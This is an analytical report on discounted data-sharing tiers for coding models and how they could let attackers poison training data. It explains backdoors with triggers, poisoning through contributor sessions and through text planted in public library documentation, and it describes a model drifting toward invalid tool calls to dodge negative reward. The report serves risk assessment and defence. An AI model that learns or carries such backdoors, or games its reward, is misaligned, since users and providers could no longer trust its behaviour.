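# Discounted data-sharing tiers and the poisoning of coding models

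## How use of a coding model becomes training data

Some companies that sell access to coding models charge less, or nothing, to customers who let them train later models on their usage data. Meta does this with the Contributor tier of its Muse Spark models. *Models*, a page in Meta's developer documentation, describes "heavily discounted pricing" in exchange for permission to train future models on the customer's prompts and the model's replies. Contributor customers get the same model that Meta sells at full price.

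A data-sharing tier is any form of access to a model that comes with this permission, and a discounted tier is one whose price the provider has cut in return. Contributors are the people and organisations on a data-sharing tier, with or without a discount. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, may train on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant from April 24 onward unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Le Recul's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports a similar default in subscriptions to Muse Code, Meta's coding agent.

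Training on customer data creates a security problem because the provider also trains on whatever a hostile customer sends, unless something removes it before training.

### Tokens, agents and sessions

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English. Providers charge per million tokens, with a higher price for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). They often charge much less for input they still hold in a cache from a previous request. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Contributor prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 on the standard tier.

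The difference is a fraction of a cent for a short chat, but it starts to matter with a coding agent, a model running in a loop with tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes one built by the company that makes the Cursor code editor. The model, Composer 2, starts with standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, information about recent files, the user's earlier messages and the current task. It can then read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. After each action it receives the result and chooses the next action based on everything so far. The end product is usually a set of changed files, though people also use the agent to answer questions, write plans or monitor long-running jobs.

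In a talk on Cursor's training that AI Engineer published, the speaker said a single run involves hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls. Before any saving from the cache, a run that reads one million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost about $1.68 at Meta's standard prices and 12 cents at the Contributor prices, a difference that adds up for someone who runs an agent all day.

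A session is the full record of one such task, including the files the agent read, the commands it ran and their results. The user types very little of it. In CursorBench, an internal test set that Cursor built from its engineers' real sessions, the median task description is 390 characters, or about a hundred tokens. Nearly everything else in a session comes from files, command output and the model. Vercel, which resells access to Meta's models, warns customers that an agent can read terminal output, generated files and neighbouring directories, so more may reach Meta than the developer meant to send. The warning is about privacy, but this access also means that some of the text in a session may come from strangers, for instance from a code library the developer downloaded.

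### What the provider can record

Interaction data means the prompts, outputs, files, tool results and ratings that a provider can keep when someone uses a coding model. GitHub gives an unusually detailed list for Copilot. It may collect and train on the inputs a user sends, the outputs the user accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository (the project's folder of code and its history), how the user navigates it, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers, but it may collect and train on the parts of a private repository that Copilot processes while the user is working on it.

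Muse Code logs every model call, tool run, approval and edit, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026). The log is stored on the user's machine so that the agent can resume after a crash. It shows how complete a record the software can make, but Meta describes the data it receives as prompts and completions. An agent's prompts include any files and command results that the software has passed to the model.

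Feedback is the part of the record that indicates approval or disapproval. Ratings are explicit feedback, but most users seldom give them. Providers can also infer approval from behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this by tracking, among other things, whether the agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user follows up with a dissatisfied message.

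### One session on its way into a model

Suppose a developer on a discounted tier asks an agent to find out why a program prints dates in the wrong order. The agent searches the code, opens four files, changes one and runs the tests. A test fails, the agent corrects its change, and the tests pass. The developer rewrites one line by hand and keeps the rest.

The provider first logs the session on its servers. It may then remove personal data, such as the customer names in a test file. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states in general terms that the company takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets before using them. Removing personal data does not stop a malicious contributor, because the planted material need not contain any.

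The provider then selects which sessions to train on, since a provider with millions of sessions has no reason to use them all. The share of submitted sessions it selects is the inclusion rate. It might prefer sessions in which the tests passed, difficult sessions, or sessions in a programming language where the current model is weak. Selection rules can teach a model bad habits even when nobody is attacking the system. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model had issued an invalid tool call. Training then pushed the model towards issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

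Filtering removes sessions that the provider would never want to train on, such as duplicates, spam, leaked passwords and, if the provider looks for them, attempts to manipulate the model. A provider may select and filter sessions in one pass, but the distinction matters because a high inclusion rate helps an attacker, while a good filter hinders one. An outsider who knows neither the inclusion rate nor the share of malicious sessions that pass the filter can only guess at the product of the two.

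If the date-printing session survives, the provider can use it in several ways, and each one gives the contributor a different kind of influence.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Providers often follow it with continued pretraining on material from one field. Cursor, for example, took Kimi K2.5, an existing model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on a mix that was mostly code. If a session is included at this stage, the model learns to predict all of it, as with any other document, so the developer's words and the contents of the four files can count as much as the agent's replies.

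In supervised fine-tuning, the provider trains the model to reproduce example responses. Cursor's report describes a short phase of this on targeted coding tasks. The date-printing session would make a decent training example, with the request and the files as the question and the successful fix as the answer. Here the provider normally trains only on the answer, which its own model wrote, so a contributor who wants a particular answer in the data has to get the model to produce it first.

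Preference tuning makes a model more likely to produce approved responses and less likely to produce disapproved ones. When a developer rewrites a line of the agent's code, the rewrite can serve as the approved response and the original as the disapproved one. A thumbs-down can also mark a response as disapproved. At this stage the contributor supplies the judgment, and can give a false one as easily as an honest one.

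Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, each scored with a reward. In the main training of Composer 2, Cursor sampled a coding problem, let the model attempt it several times in a simulated environment, and adjusted the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to make better attempts more likely. The reward depended on the quality of the code, with extra terms for things like style and communication. If a provider rebuilt the date-printing task as such an exercise, the contributor would have chosen the problem and perhaps the surrounding files, but would not have set the score.

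Cursor also runs a second form, which it calls real-time RL, where the score does come from users. Jackson and colleagues give the fullest public account of the route from use to training. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs its tests and releases the next version. One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the method raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. So feedback from ordinary users, in aggregate, measurably changes a model within a working day. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say progress requires large batches, which suggests that a single honest user has very little effect.

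Finally, a provider may keep a session for evaluation only. Cursor's test set of its engineers' tasks is an example. Such a session doesn't change the model's weights, but it can influence which version the company releases.

Opting out doesn't remove data that have already gone through these stages. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user who switches off data sharing keeps new sessions out of future training, but the old data stay in training runs that have already begun and in models already trained. Similarly, if a provider discovers a malicious account after training on its data, closing the account doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

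Outsiders can see fairly well where this route starts and ends, but very little of what happens in between. OpenAI's explanation does not cover how the company chooses conversations, whether it screens them for planted material, or which stage of training uses them. GitHub reports that data from Microsoft employees improved its models, with higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but does not name the training stage. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists training data and methods among the things Meta did not disclose about Muse Spark 1.1, an earlier model in the company's series. Even Cursor, which published its recipe, withheld the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for the later Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Any estimate of what an attacker could do through a discounted tier must therefore assume how much of the data is included,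 how it is filtered, and which training stage uses it.

### Data poisoning and the attacker's aims

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is a behaviour learned from such data that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be as simple as an odd phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a harmless backdoor. They trained a model on data that included poisoned examples, so that it would continue an English text in English, but switch to German if the text ended with the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 90 out of 100 such prompts produce German, the rate is 90%. The researchers also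 measured clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English, and checked that phrases resembling the trigger had no effect. An attacker wants the backdoor to respond reliably to the trigger and to nothing else, since a model that switched to German at random would soon attract attention.

Besides a backdoor, an attacker might want a general shift in the model's behavior that affects every user. For example, a software company might want coding models to recommend its date library more often, with no trigger involved. An attacker, perhaps a competitor, may also just want to make the model worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes a related division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which separates availability poisoning (general degradation) from targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning. These aims can overlap, since a backdoor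 can degrade a model's output when triggered. In their largest experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after the trigger. They treat this collapse as a different kind of change from the switch to German, and suggest that precise changes may make attacks more potent.

The provider's ordinary checks catch some kinds of poisoning better than others. Cursor tests every new version for regressions before release, and a model that had become noticeably worse at programming would probably fail. A model that had learned to favour one library could pass the same tests for months, because its code would still work and nobody is tracking which libraries it uses. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the model's answers look normal unless a test happens to contain the trigger.

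How serious these risks are for a discounted tier depends first on which users share their data. The opt-in rate, the share of eligible users who agree to share, determines how much honest data is mixed in with a hostile contribution. The kind of user also matters. If large firms stay out while hobbyists, students and people running many cheap automated jobs opt in, the provider trains on data from an unrepresentative group of users even without an attack.

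A large pool of contributors may not prevent one party from influencing the model, whether it uses one account or a thousand. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data, and 250 were enough in their main experiments. However, their attacker could write training examples freely, whereas a contributor can only send prompts and files, react to the model's output, and hope that the provider selects the result for training. No known published study has tested that route on a discounted tier, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

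## What providers offer and what their terms disclose

Companies get permission to train on coding sessions in several ways. Meta offers a discount, and GitHub includes users unless they opt out. OpenAI gives free tokens to customers who agree. Google makes its coding agent free and trains on users' code in return, while Anthropic asks organisations to share their sessions but offers no discount. The arrangement affects how much an attacker has to pay, whether the attacker leaves a payment trail, and how many honest sessions are mixed with the poisoned ones.

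### Discounts for opting in

Meta launched the Contributor tier in August 2026, together with Muse Code. For a coding agent, the discount is larger than the basic prices suggest. An agent resends the whole conversation with every step, so most of its input is already in Meta's cache. The tier cuts the price of cached input from 15 cents per million tokens to 0.2 cents, a factor of 75, while new input is 12.5 times cheaper and output about 21 times cheaper. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the earlier example session, with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output, would cost about 69 cents at standard prices and 3 cents on the Contributor tier.

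In exchange, contributors accept lower rate limits. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) gives the launch limits as 60 requests and 2.1 million tokens a minute. Nugraha's *Meta Muse Code pricing* (2026), a guide for the software company eesel, lists the limits as of August 17 as 100 requests and 3 million tokens a minute, compared with 3,000 requests and 4 million tokens on the standard tier. Meta applies the limits to a whole team, so creating extra API keys (the passwords software uses to call the model) doesn't raise them. The request limit restricts an agent more than the token limit, because every step is a request. At 100 requests a minute, a team could still complete 720 sessions of 200 requests each per day.

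Meta asks API customers for a payment method and charges it whenever the balance reaches a threshold, which may rise as the customer keeps paying. Nugraha describes no identity check beyond this. Some people can also use the tier without paying Meta. Vercel, a reseller, gives users who have never paid it $5 of credits every 30 days, enough for 50 million tokens of new input at Contributor prices, according to its *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. Another reseller, LLM Gateway, forwards a "safety identifier" to Meta, according to its *Meta Contributor API*. Presumably this lets Meta block one of the reseller's customers without blocking them all.

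Meta seems to police the tier. Nugraha quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who lost access to the Contributor model without warning, for "policy violations", while working on a data-science project and some Apple security research. This is one person's account, and it concerns how someone used the model. We can't tell from it whether Meta also checks sessions for attempts to influence the next model. Such attempts could look like ordinary programming.

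OpenAI's offer is smaller. The company does not train on API traffic by default, but the owner of an organisation's account can turn sharing on for some or all of its projects. In return, the organisation gets up to a million free tokens a day across the larger models and up to ten million across the smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Customers in the two lowest of OpenAI's five usage tiers, which depend largely on past spending, get a quarter of those amounts. At the prices Nugraha lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the larger models, a million tokens are worth between $5 (if all are input) and $30 (if all are output).

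OpenAI charges its normal price after the first million tokens in a day, and one long agent session can use that many. If a request would take the day's total over the limit, OpenAI bills the entire request. Meta's discount applies to every token within its rate limit.

OpenAI also excludes "tool use" from the free allowance. This could mean any request in which the model can call a tool, in which case a coding agent would get almost nothing free. It could also mean only the separate charges for tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search. The second reading seems more likely to me because the list of eligible models includes several Codex models, which OpenAI built for coding agents.

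OpenAI publishes no criteria for who qualifies. Customers check their settings to see whether the offer appears, and they need a positive account balance to use it. Enterprise customers can't share their traffic, and neither can accounts with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store what the customer sends.

Two other OpenAI offers cover material that customers write themselves. An organisation that shares its evaluations (its own tests of a model) can run up to seven a week for free. The other offer covers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a private version of a model on its own tasks and scoring rules. Customers who share the data from such a job pay less to use the resulting model. If OpenAI reused those tasks and rules in its own training, a malicious customer would have more direct influence than through a coding session, where the model writes the answers.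 OpenAI says only that it will use shared data to "inform future evaluation and training of models".

### Sharing by default

The GitHub default that began on April 24, 2026 covers the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and does not change their prices. GitHub promises that users who opt out keep all features. It exempts Copilot Business and Enterprise and all enterprise-owned repositories. It also carried over the choice of anyone who had already refused data collection for product improvement.

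In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub bases its AI development on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require the user's consent. Many contributors may therefore never have decided whether to share their data for training. A default like this helps an attacker because sharing data doesn't stand out, but it also brings in honest users who wouldn't have sought a discount.

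Meta's default for Muse Code subscriptions likewise stays on until the subscriber turns it off, according to *Muse Code* (2026), a page from Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents. For customers who pay by the token, Nugraha found that Meta's documents were inconsistent at launch. The launch post described Muse Code as starting on the Contributor tier, while the configuration page listed the standard model as the default. A developer who relied on the wrong page could have accidentally shared a company's code.

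The French company Mistral trains on data from its Vibe assistant unless the user opts out, and it opts enterprise customers out by default. But users on any plan who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment authorise the company to use the rating and the conversation, according to Mistral's *Do you use my user data to train my artificial intelligence models*. So a customer whose ordinary sessions are excluded from training can still send Mistral a rated conversation, which is the kind of data that preference tuning needs.

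### Free access and unpaid sharing

People can use Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, for free if they accept that Google may train on their code, according to the guide *Do AI Coding Agents train on your data?* Using a paid API key on a professional account keeps the code out of training. The guide is undated and wrong about Anthropic's current policy, so its account of Google may also be out of date. Nugraha puts the free allowance at 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, which would be enough for five of the 200-request sessions above.

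Mistral also has a Free mode in which it may train on inputs and outputs, but this mode is less useful for automating a large number of sessions. Customers can create API keys in Free mode, but Mistral rejects requests to its models until the customer buys credits or moves to a plan that includes API use.

Meta has given away credits, too. Nugraha quotes a Hacker News commenter who received $20 in credits when Muse Spark 1.1 came out and later noticed new small print allowing Meta to use content for "product improvement" while the credits lasted. If the commenter is right, the terms changed after some people had accepted the credits but before they had spent them.

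Anthropic sets different terms for individuals and organisations. Users on its consumer plans choose whether to allow training on their data, including sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As of January 2026, Anthropic kept users' data for five years if they allowed training and for 30 days if they refused, according to *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026). A session stored for five years could be used to train a much later model, even if Anthropic didn't use it for an earlier one.

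Organisations can share their Claude Code sessions through a separate scheme, Anthropic's Development Partner Program. *About the Development Partner Program* mentions no discount or other payment. An administrator enrols the whole organisation, and Anthropic informs every member. Anthropic stores the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves. An attacker would have to pay full price to submit data this way, which might be worthwhile if Anthropic trusted partners' data more than other data, but the programme's terms don't indicate that it does.

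| Offer | Price effect | Sharing by default? | Data covered | Who is excluded | Filtering disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Contributor tier, through the API | 92% off new input, 95% off output, 99% off cached input | No, the customer picks the Contributor model | Prompts and completions | Standard-tier customers | General curation of all training data |
| Muse Code subscriptions, as described by Amplifying | None listed | Yes | Content shared in Contributor mode | Subscribers who turn it off | None specific to subscriptions |
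| OpenAI shared API traffic | Up to 1 million or 10 million free tokens a day, depending on the model | No | Inputs and outputs of the chosen projects | Enterprise and zero-retention accounts | Steps to reduce personal information |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | None | Yes | Inputs, outputs, surrounding code, ratings | Business and Enterprise plans, users who opt out | Removal of sensitive data, de-identification |
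| Anthropic Development Partner Program | None mentioned | No | Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's own API | Zero-retention accounts | Training data kept apart from other customer information |
| Google Gemini CLI, free use | Free access | Yes | The user's code | Professional accounts with a paid key | Not established |

### Other people's code

Anyone who accepts one of these offers also hands over other people's material, because the agent sends the provider every file it reads. Some agents send more than the files they read. *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* (Arize, 2026) compared five popular agents and found that Grok sent far more than its task required.

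The contributor may not have written any of those files, and their employer may own the repository. Other people wrote the libraries the project depends on. An open-source licence may allow wide reuse, but those people did not agree to Meta's terms or get a share of the discount. A log that the agent prints while looking for a bug may contain customers' names. The contributor often doesn't know which files the agent opened, let alone who owns them.

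An organisation that shares data with OpenAI confirms that it has the necessary permissions, and OpenAI asks it to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. Vercel gives more practical advice for Meta's tier. It recommends using the tier for work that is public, synthetic, permissively licensed or explicitly approved for sharing, and restricting the directory in which the agent works. Both approaches depend on the developer predicting what the agent will read.

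Washington State University forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on its code unless they have turned off AI training and obtained written approval, according to its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*. The rule is needed because GitHub's exemption for business plans depends on the plan and on who owns the repository, so a copy of the same code in an employee's personal repository might not qualify.

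An attacker also need not be a contributor. Someone could plant text in the documentation of a public software library and wait for honest developers' agents to read it. The developers would then submit the poisoned data and pay for the tokens. Checking contributors' identities would not stop this, since every account would belong to a real, well-meaning customer.

### Did shared sessions make coding agents better?

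Mario Zechner, who develops the open-source tool Pi, believes shared sessions have already proved very valuable. InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report on Meta's discount, quotes him as saying that coding agents improved greatly between April and October 2025 because Claude Code stored all sessions by default and used them for reinforcement learning.

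Anthropic's terms fit this explanation poorly. The company does not train on commercial customers' data by default, which excludes many Claude Code sessions unless the organisation chose to share them. Anthropic introduced the training choice for consumer plans only at the end of August 2025, near the end of the period Zechner describes. Sessions from consumers who agreed then could have contributed to later models, but they can hardly explain improvements in models Anthropic had released by the summer.

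Terms set out what a company may do, so they don't show what Anthropic actually trained on. It could, for example, have used its own staff's sessions without any customer's permission. But the quotation includes no measurement, and companies can also improve coding agents through reinforcement learning on tasks they build themselves, as Cursor did in the main training of Composer 2. Cursor's live test of training on users' reactions is better evidence that interaction data help, but the gain was much smaller than the jump Zechner describes.

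Meta evidently thinks the data are worth a large discount. It had trouble getting such data elsewhere, and in June, after internal criticism, it paused a programme that tracked its employees' computer use, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026), another summary of the TechCrunch report. Meta did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the tier.

### What the terms leave out

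The filters that providers describe mostly protect privacy, so they would do little against planted material. Gizchina writes that Meta anonymises and aggregates everything it collects, but cites no document. Providers may well run other filters without disclosing them, because an attacker who knew the rules could write sessions to get past them.

How long Meta keeps data from the Contributor tier is also unclear. LLM Gateway lists the retention period as "Unknown", but confirms that prompts are logged. By the time it launched Muse Code, Meta had begun to accept requests for zero data retention, which customers have to make through its sales department. The retention period determines how many future models Meta could train on a contributor's sessions, and how long it has to find and delete a bad session before training.

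European rules require providers to publish a summary of their training data, but Meta's doesn't supply the missing figures. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that the company trained Muse Spark on user interactions with its AI. It puts the text data at more than ten trillion tokens and mentions "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings". Meta last updated this version in July, a month before it launched Muse Code, and the latest data in it are from June, so it doesn't show how Meta handles sessions from Muse Code's contributors. The form requires only a yes or no on user data, without a share, a selection rule or a training stage, so Meta would give the same answer whether it added a few thousand Contributor sessions or billions.

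## Who accepts a discount for sharing data

A discounted tier attracts customers who would save the most money or who least mind sharing their data, so its contributors are unlikely to resemble a provider's customers as a whole. Attackers lose almost nothing by sharing, and they join because they want the provider to train on their data.

### Saving against disclosure

An honest user should accept the discount when the saving exceeds the cost of disclosure:

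*d* × *T* > *c*

Here *d* is the price cut per token, *T* is the number of tokens the user buys, and *c* is the user's loss, in money terms, from letting the provider train on the sessions.

*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) uses nearly the same rule and splits the cost into two parts. The intrinsic part is a taste for privacy that doesn't depend on what the company does with the data, such as a developer's dislike of leaving a record. The instrumental part is the economic loss a person expects from what the data reveal. A start-up has this kind of cost if it worries that its unreleased product will turn up in code suggested to a competitor.

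The investor Tunguz calculates that Meta's tier saves $1.24 per million tokens for an agent that reads 30 tokens for every one it writes. That is $4,539 a year for someone who uses ten million tokens a day, and about $454,000 a year for a company that uses a billion a day.

These figures are too high for most agents because they ignore the cache. OpenRouter's *Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor* (2026), a listing by another reseller, puts the average price customers actually pay for input at just under one cent per million tokens, which implies that about 92% of the input comes from the cache. With that much caching, the standard tier is also much cheaper, and the saving shrinks to about 35 cents per million tokens. The user of ten million tokens a day then saves around $1,300 a year, and someone who uses ten million a month saves $3.50 a month. Even a mild dislike of sharing would be reason enough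 for the second person to refuse.

The saving also depends on what the user would otherwise buy. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Willison estimates that in 30 days he used tokens worth $2,180 at API prices, through two subscriptions that together cost him $200 a month. Moving to Meta's tier could save him at most $200 a month, however large the discount from Meta's standard price. Siegler notes in *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens* that the Contributor price is roughly in line with that of Chinese models such as DeepSeek, so a developer who only wants cheap tokens could use those instead.

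The model therefore predicts that the discount will attract heavy users who pay for their own tokens and have little confidential code. They might be students with ambitious projects, open-source maintainers, or people running large automated jobs on public data. OpenRouter describes the tier as suited to "experimentation, learning, and early-stage" work, which is consistent with Vercel's advice to keep confidential code off it.

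Heavy users also have more reason to accept because the saving grows with every token, while the harm from disclosure probably doesn't. The second session on a codebase usually reveals less than the first. A developer can also choose a tier for each project, such as the Contributor tier for a hobby game and the standard tier for a client's billing system. The shared data would then over-represent certain kinds of work as well as certain kinds of people.

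### The attackers' share

An attacker can work on throwaway code, so *c* is close to zero. The standard tier is useless to an attacker because the provider doesn't train on its sessions. Attackers would therefore share their data even without a discount.

Suppose that attackers are a fraction *a* of all users, and that honest users opt in at a rate *s*. All the attackers become contributors, but only a fraction *s* of the honest users do. The attackers' share among contributors is then

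*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*)

If a provider has a million users, 100 of them attackers (*a* = 0.01%), and 20% of the honest users opt in, the contributors are 100 attackers and 199,980 honest users. The attackers' share of contributors is then about 0.05%, five times their share of all users. When attackers are rare, the formula is approximately *a*/*s*, so an opt-in rate of 5% would multiply their share by about 20 and a rate of 50% would multiply it by about two.

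A deeper discount persuades more honest users to share their data, which raises *s* and makes the same 100 attackers a smaller share of those who accept. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, this gives the provider little protection. The discount may even increase the number of poisoned examples, since it lets an attacker run more sessions on the same budget and may attract attackers who had no reason to use the provider before.

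The 0.01% is an illustration, as no known source measures the real figure. The formula counts users, but a provider trains on sessions. If each attacker submitted ten times as many sessions as the average honest contributor, attackers would supply about 0.5% of the sessions in the example. One person with a thousand accounts would also count as a thousand attackers.

### Paying people for their data

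Economists have measured *s* for other kinds of data. Lin's experiment fits the model well because she offered people money and recorded what they did, whereas many studies only ask about attitudes. She recruited Americans from a survey panel and analysed the choices of 2,583 of them. They first filled in what looked like ordinary market research about smartwatches, including questions about their income, education and children. She then asked whether they would share each answer with a smartwatch manufacturer, which she had invented. She therefore knew the answers of the people who refused, which a company normally can't.

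Some participants got nothing for sharing. For others, each shared answer added one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card worth $33 on average, so each answer was worth about 33 cents. Without payment, the proportion who agreed to share ranged from 29% for number of children to 50% for gender. With payment, those figures rose to 53% and 70%. The average across the nine items rose from 42% to 62%. In the formula, an increase of that size would cut the attackers' share by about a third.

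The people who still refused would have been expensive to win over. Lin estimates that the average participant valued privacy at $0.14 to $2.37, depending on the item, but that the most reluctant 5% wanted at least $2.19 to $5.08. To get a representative sample, a company might have to pay as much as $29.72 per person for a set of demographic answers. Meta has little room to increase its discount, which is already more than 90%. Making the tier free would save users only another few per cent of the standard price, so anyone who turns down the current offer would probably turn down a free one too.

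Wealthier and better-educated participants were less willing to share, and members of ethnic minorities were less willing than white participants. Lin warns that these are correlations, but a company buying data at a low price still gets a skewed sample.

People who refuse to share data don't always have something to hide. In another part of the experiment, Lin told some participants that the company was looking for people with high incomes who planned to buy a digital device, and that they would earn more if their answers fitted. People with high incomes were still more likely to withhold their income, because their taste for privacy outweighed the extra money. Having something to hide better explained refusals to share plans to buy a device, since the people who would lose by sharing tended to hide their answers. So a provider can't tell from a refusal whether a developer has valuable code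 or just dislikes sharing.

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for data that people might guard more closely, such as their posts, likes and lists of friends. Participants accepted or refused a series of prices and then typed an exact figure, under rules that rewarded honest answers. The average was about $64 per item, counting the roughly one-fifth of valuations above $100 as $100. Lin and Strulov-Shlain also estimate that raising the price by 10% brings in roughly 7% more data. If this held for coding sessions, a 10% larger payment would raise an opt-in rate of 20% to 21.4% and lower the attackers' share from 0.050% to 0.047%.

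An answer about age and a list of Facebook friends are both quite different from a company's source code, and the hundredfold range in what people ask for them shows how much the type of data matters. We can't use these prices to estimate what a developer would want for sharing a session. Developers are more likely to follow the same general pattern, in which a modest payment persuades many people but a sizeable minority hold out for far more.

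### Defaults and the way the offer is put

The model treats *c* as a fixed amount that each user knows, but in experiments people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Lin and Strulov-Shlain randomly varied the default choice and the range of prices offered. Some participants started with sharing already selected (an opt-out default), some with refusal selected (opt-in), and some had to choose for themselves. Prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. The final version of *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* reports that the opt-out default lowered the amount people wanted by 22% compared with opt-in, and the lower price range lowered it by 37% compared with the higher one.

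The list of lower prices also raised the proportion who refused to share at any price from 15.5% to 21.2%, which Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe as a possible backlash. Nielsen (2024), a legal scholar, likewise found a resistance to selling data that remained when the terms of the sale changed. Some developers may therefore reject Meta's explicit trade but leave GitHub's unpaid default switched on.

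In the Facebook experiment, the younger, poorer and less educated participants wanted less money for their data and were also easier to sway. A company that picks whichever design brings in the most data can therefore make its sample less representative. Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculated that switching from the design that collects the most data to the least biased one would reduce the bias by 46.5% on average, while collecting 7.7% less data. When most people already share, bringing in more data can instead make the sample more representative, because the newcomers then come from the groups that had been missing.

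How much people value privacy depends partly on whether they are asked to sell it or buy it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment comparing the money people would accept to reveal private information with the money they would pay to protect it. The gap was large compared with those found for ordinary consumer goods. Meta presents its cheap tier as a discount for sharing, but it could present the same two prices as a low standard rate and an expensive private option. The saving in the model would be the same, but more people would probably share, since people tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it.

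Such inconsistency is common. *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, a study of whether privacy choices are rational, found that only a third of participants were consistent both in choosing which information to share and in pricing it. Their choices still correlated with their privacy behaviour outside the experiment, so they weren't random. The model may therefore work reasonably well for groups but fail for many of the individuals in them.

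European consent rules provide evidence from outside the laboratory, though companies weren't paying people to consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to ask before processing many kinds of personal data. Lin cites an estimate that European websites lost 12.5% of their recorded traffic as a result. That figure doesn't measure how many people refused, and many sites designed their consent banners to discourage refusal.

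In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) randomised the design of cookie banners in a field experiment. When the banner didn't push users either way, they accepted all cookies more than half the time. When an option was hidden behind extra clicks, many users chose one that was easier to reach. Many also closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied.

If developers behave similarly, defaults such as GitHub's will produce a high *s* and keep the attackers' share close to their share of all users. A tier that users must opt into, such as Meta's, could have a much lower *s* despite the discount.

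### Opt-in rates for AI services

No known publication gives the opt-in rate for a discounted AI tier. The closest figure is from Cursor, which had stated by May 2025 that 50% of its users had enabled Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their code out of training (Willison, 2025). If the other half allowed training, *s* would be about 50% without any discount, and attackers would be twice as common among contributors as among users.

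The 50% figure combines employers' decisions, deliberate individual choices and mistakes in unknown proportions. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that an administrator can stop members from switching it off. Individuals choose when they create an account, according to Martisiute's *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026). She allowed training by accident. The figure also doesn't show how much data each half produced. If the teams in Privacy Mode were the heaviest users, Cursor could train on much less than half of the sessions.

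### When the employer decides

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has observed that large firms keep paying for enterprise plans by the token, although a consumer subscription can be 10 to 20 times cheaper. *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95% for customers who agree* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that he attributes this mostly to data retention and IT governance. InternetUA reports that the companies choose the more expensive plans to protect their data, but IT governance also includes things like central control of accounts, which a company might pay for even if it had no secrets.

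Willison's bill is consistent with the observation, since his subscriptions gave him usage worth about eleven times what he paid. He had assumed that companies got similar discounts, but found that they were paying API prices. This doesn't show how often companies choose to pay more and how often providers don't offer them anything cheaper.

Meta's tier is a cleaner test, because the same company can buy the same model at either price. A firm that used a billion tokens a day with heavy caching would save about $128,000 a year on the Contributor tier. If it refused, it would be valuing the privacy of its sessions at more than that. For a company with hundreds of engineers, $128,000 is less than one engineer costs, so refusal is easy to understand. Siegler expects the same split, with many big businesses unable to accept for security reasons, while individuals and perhaps small businesses can.

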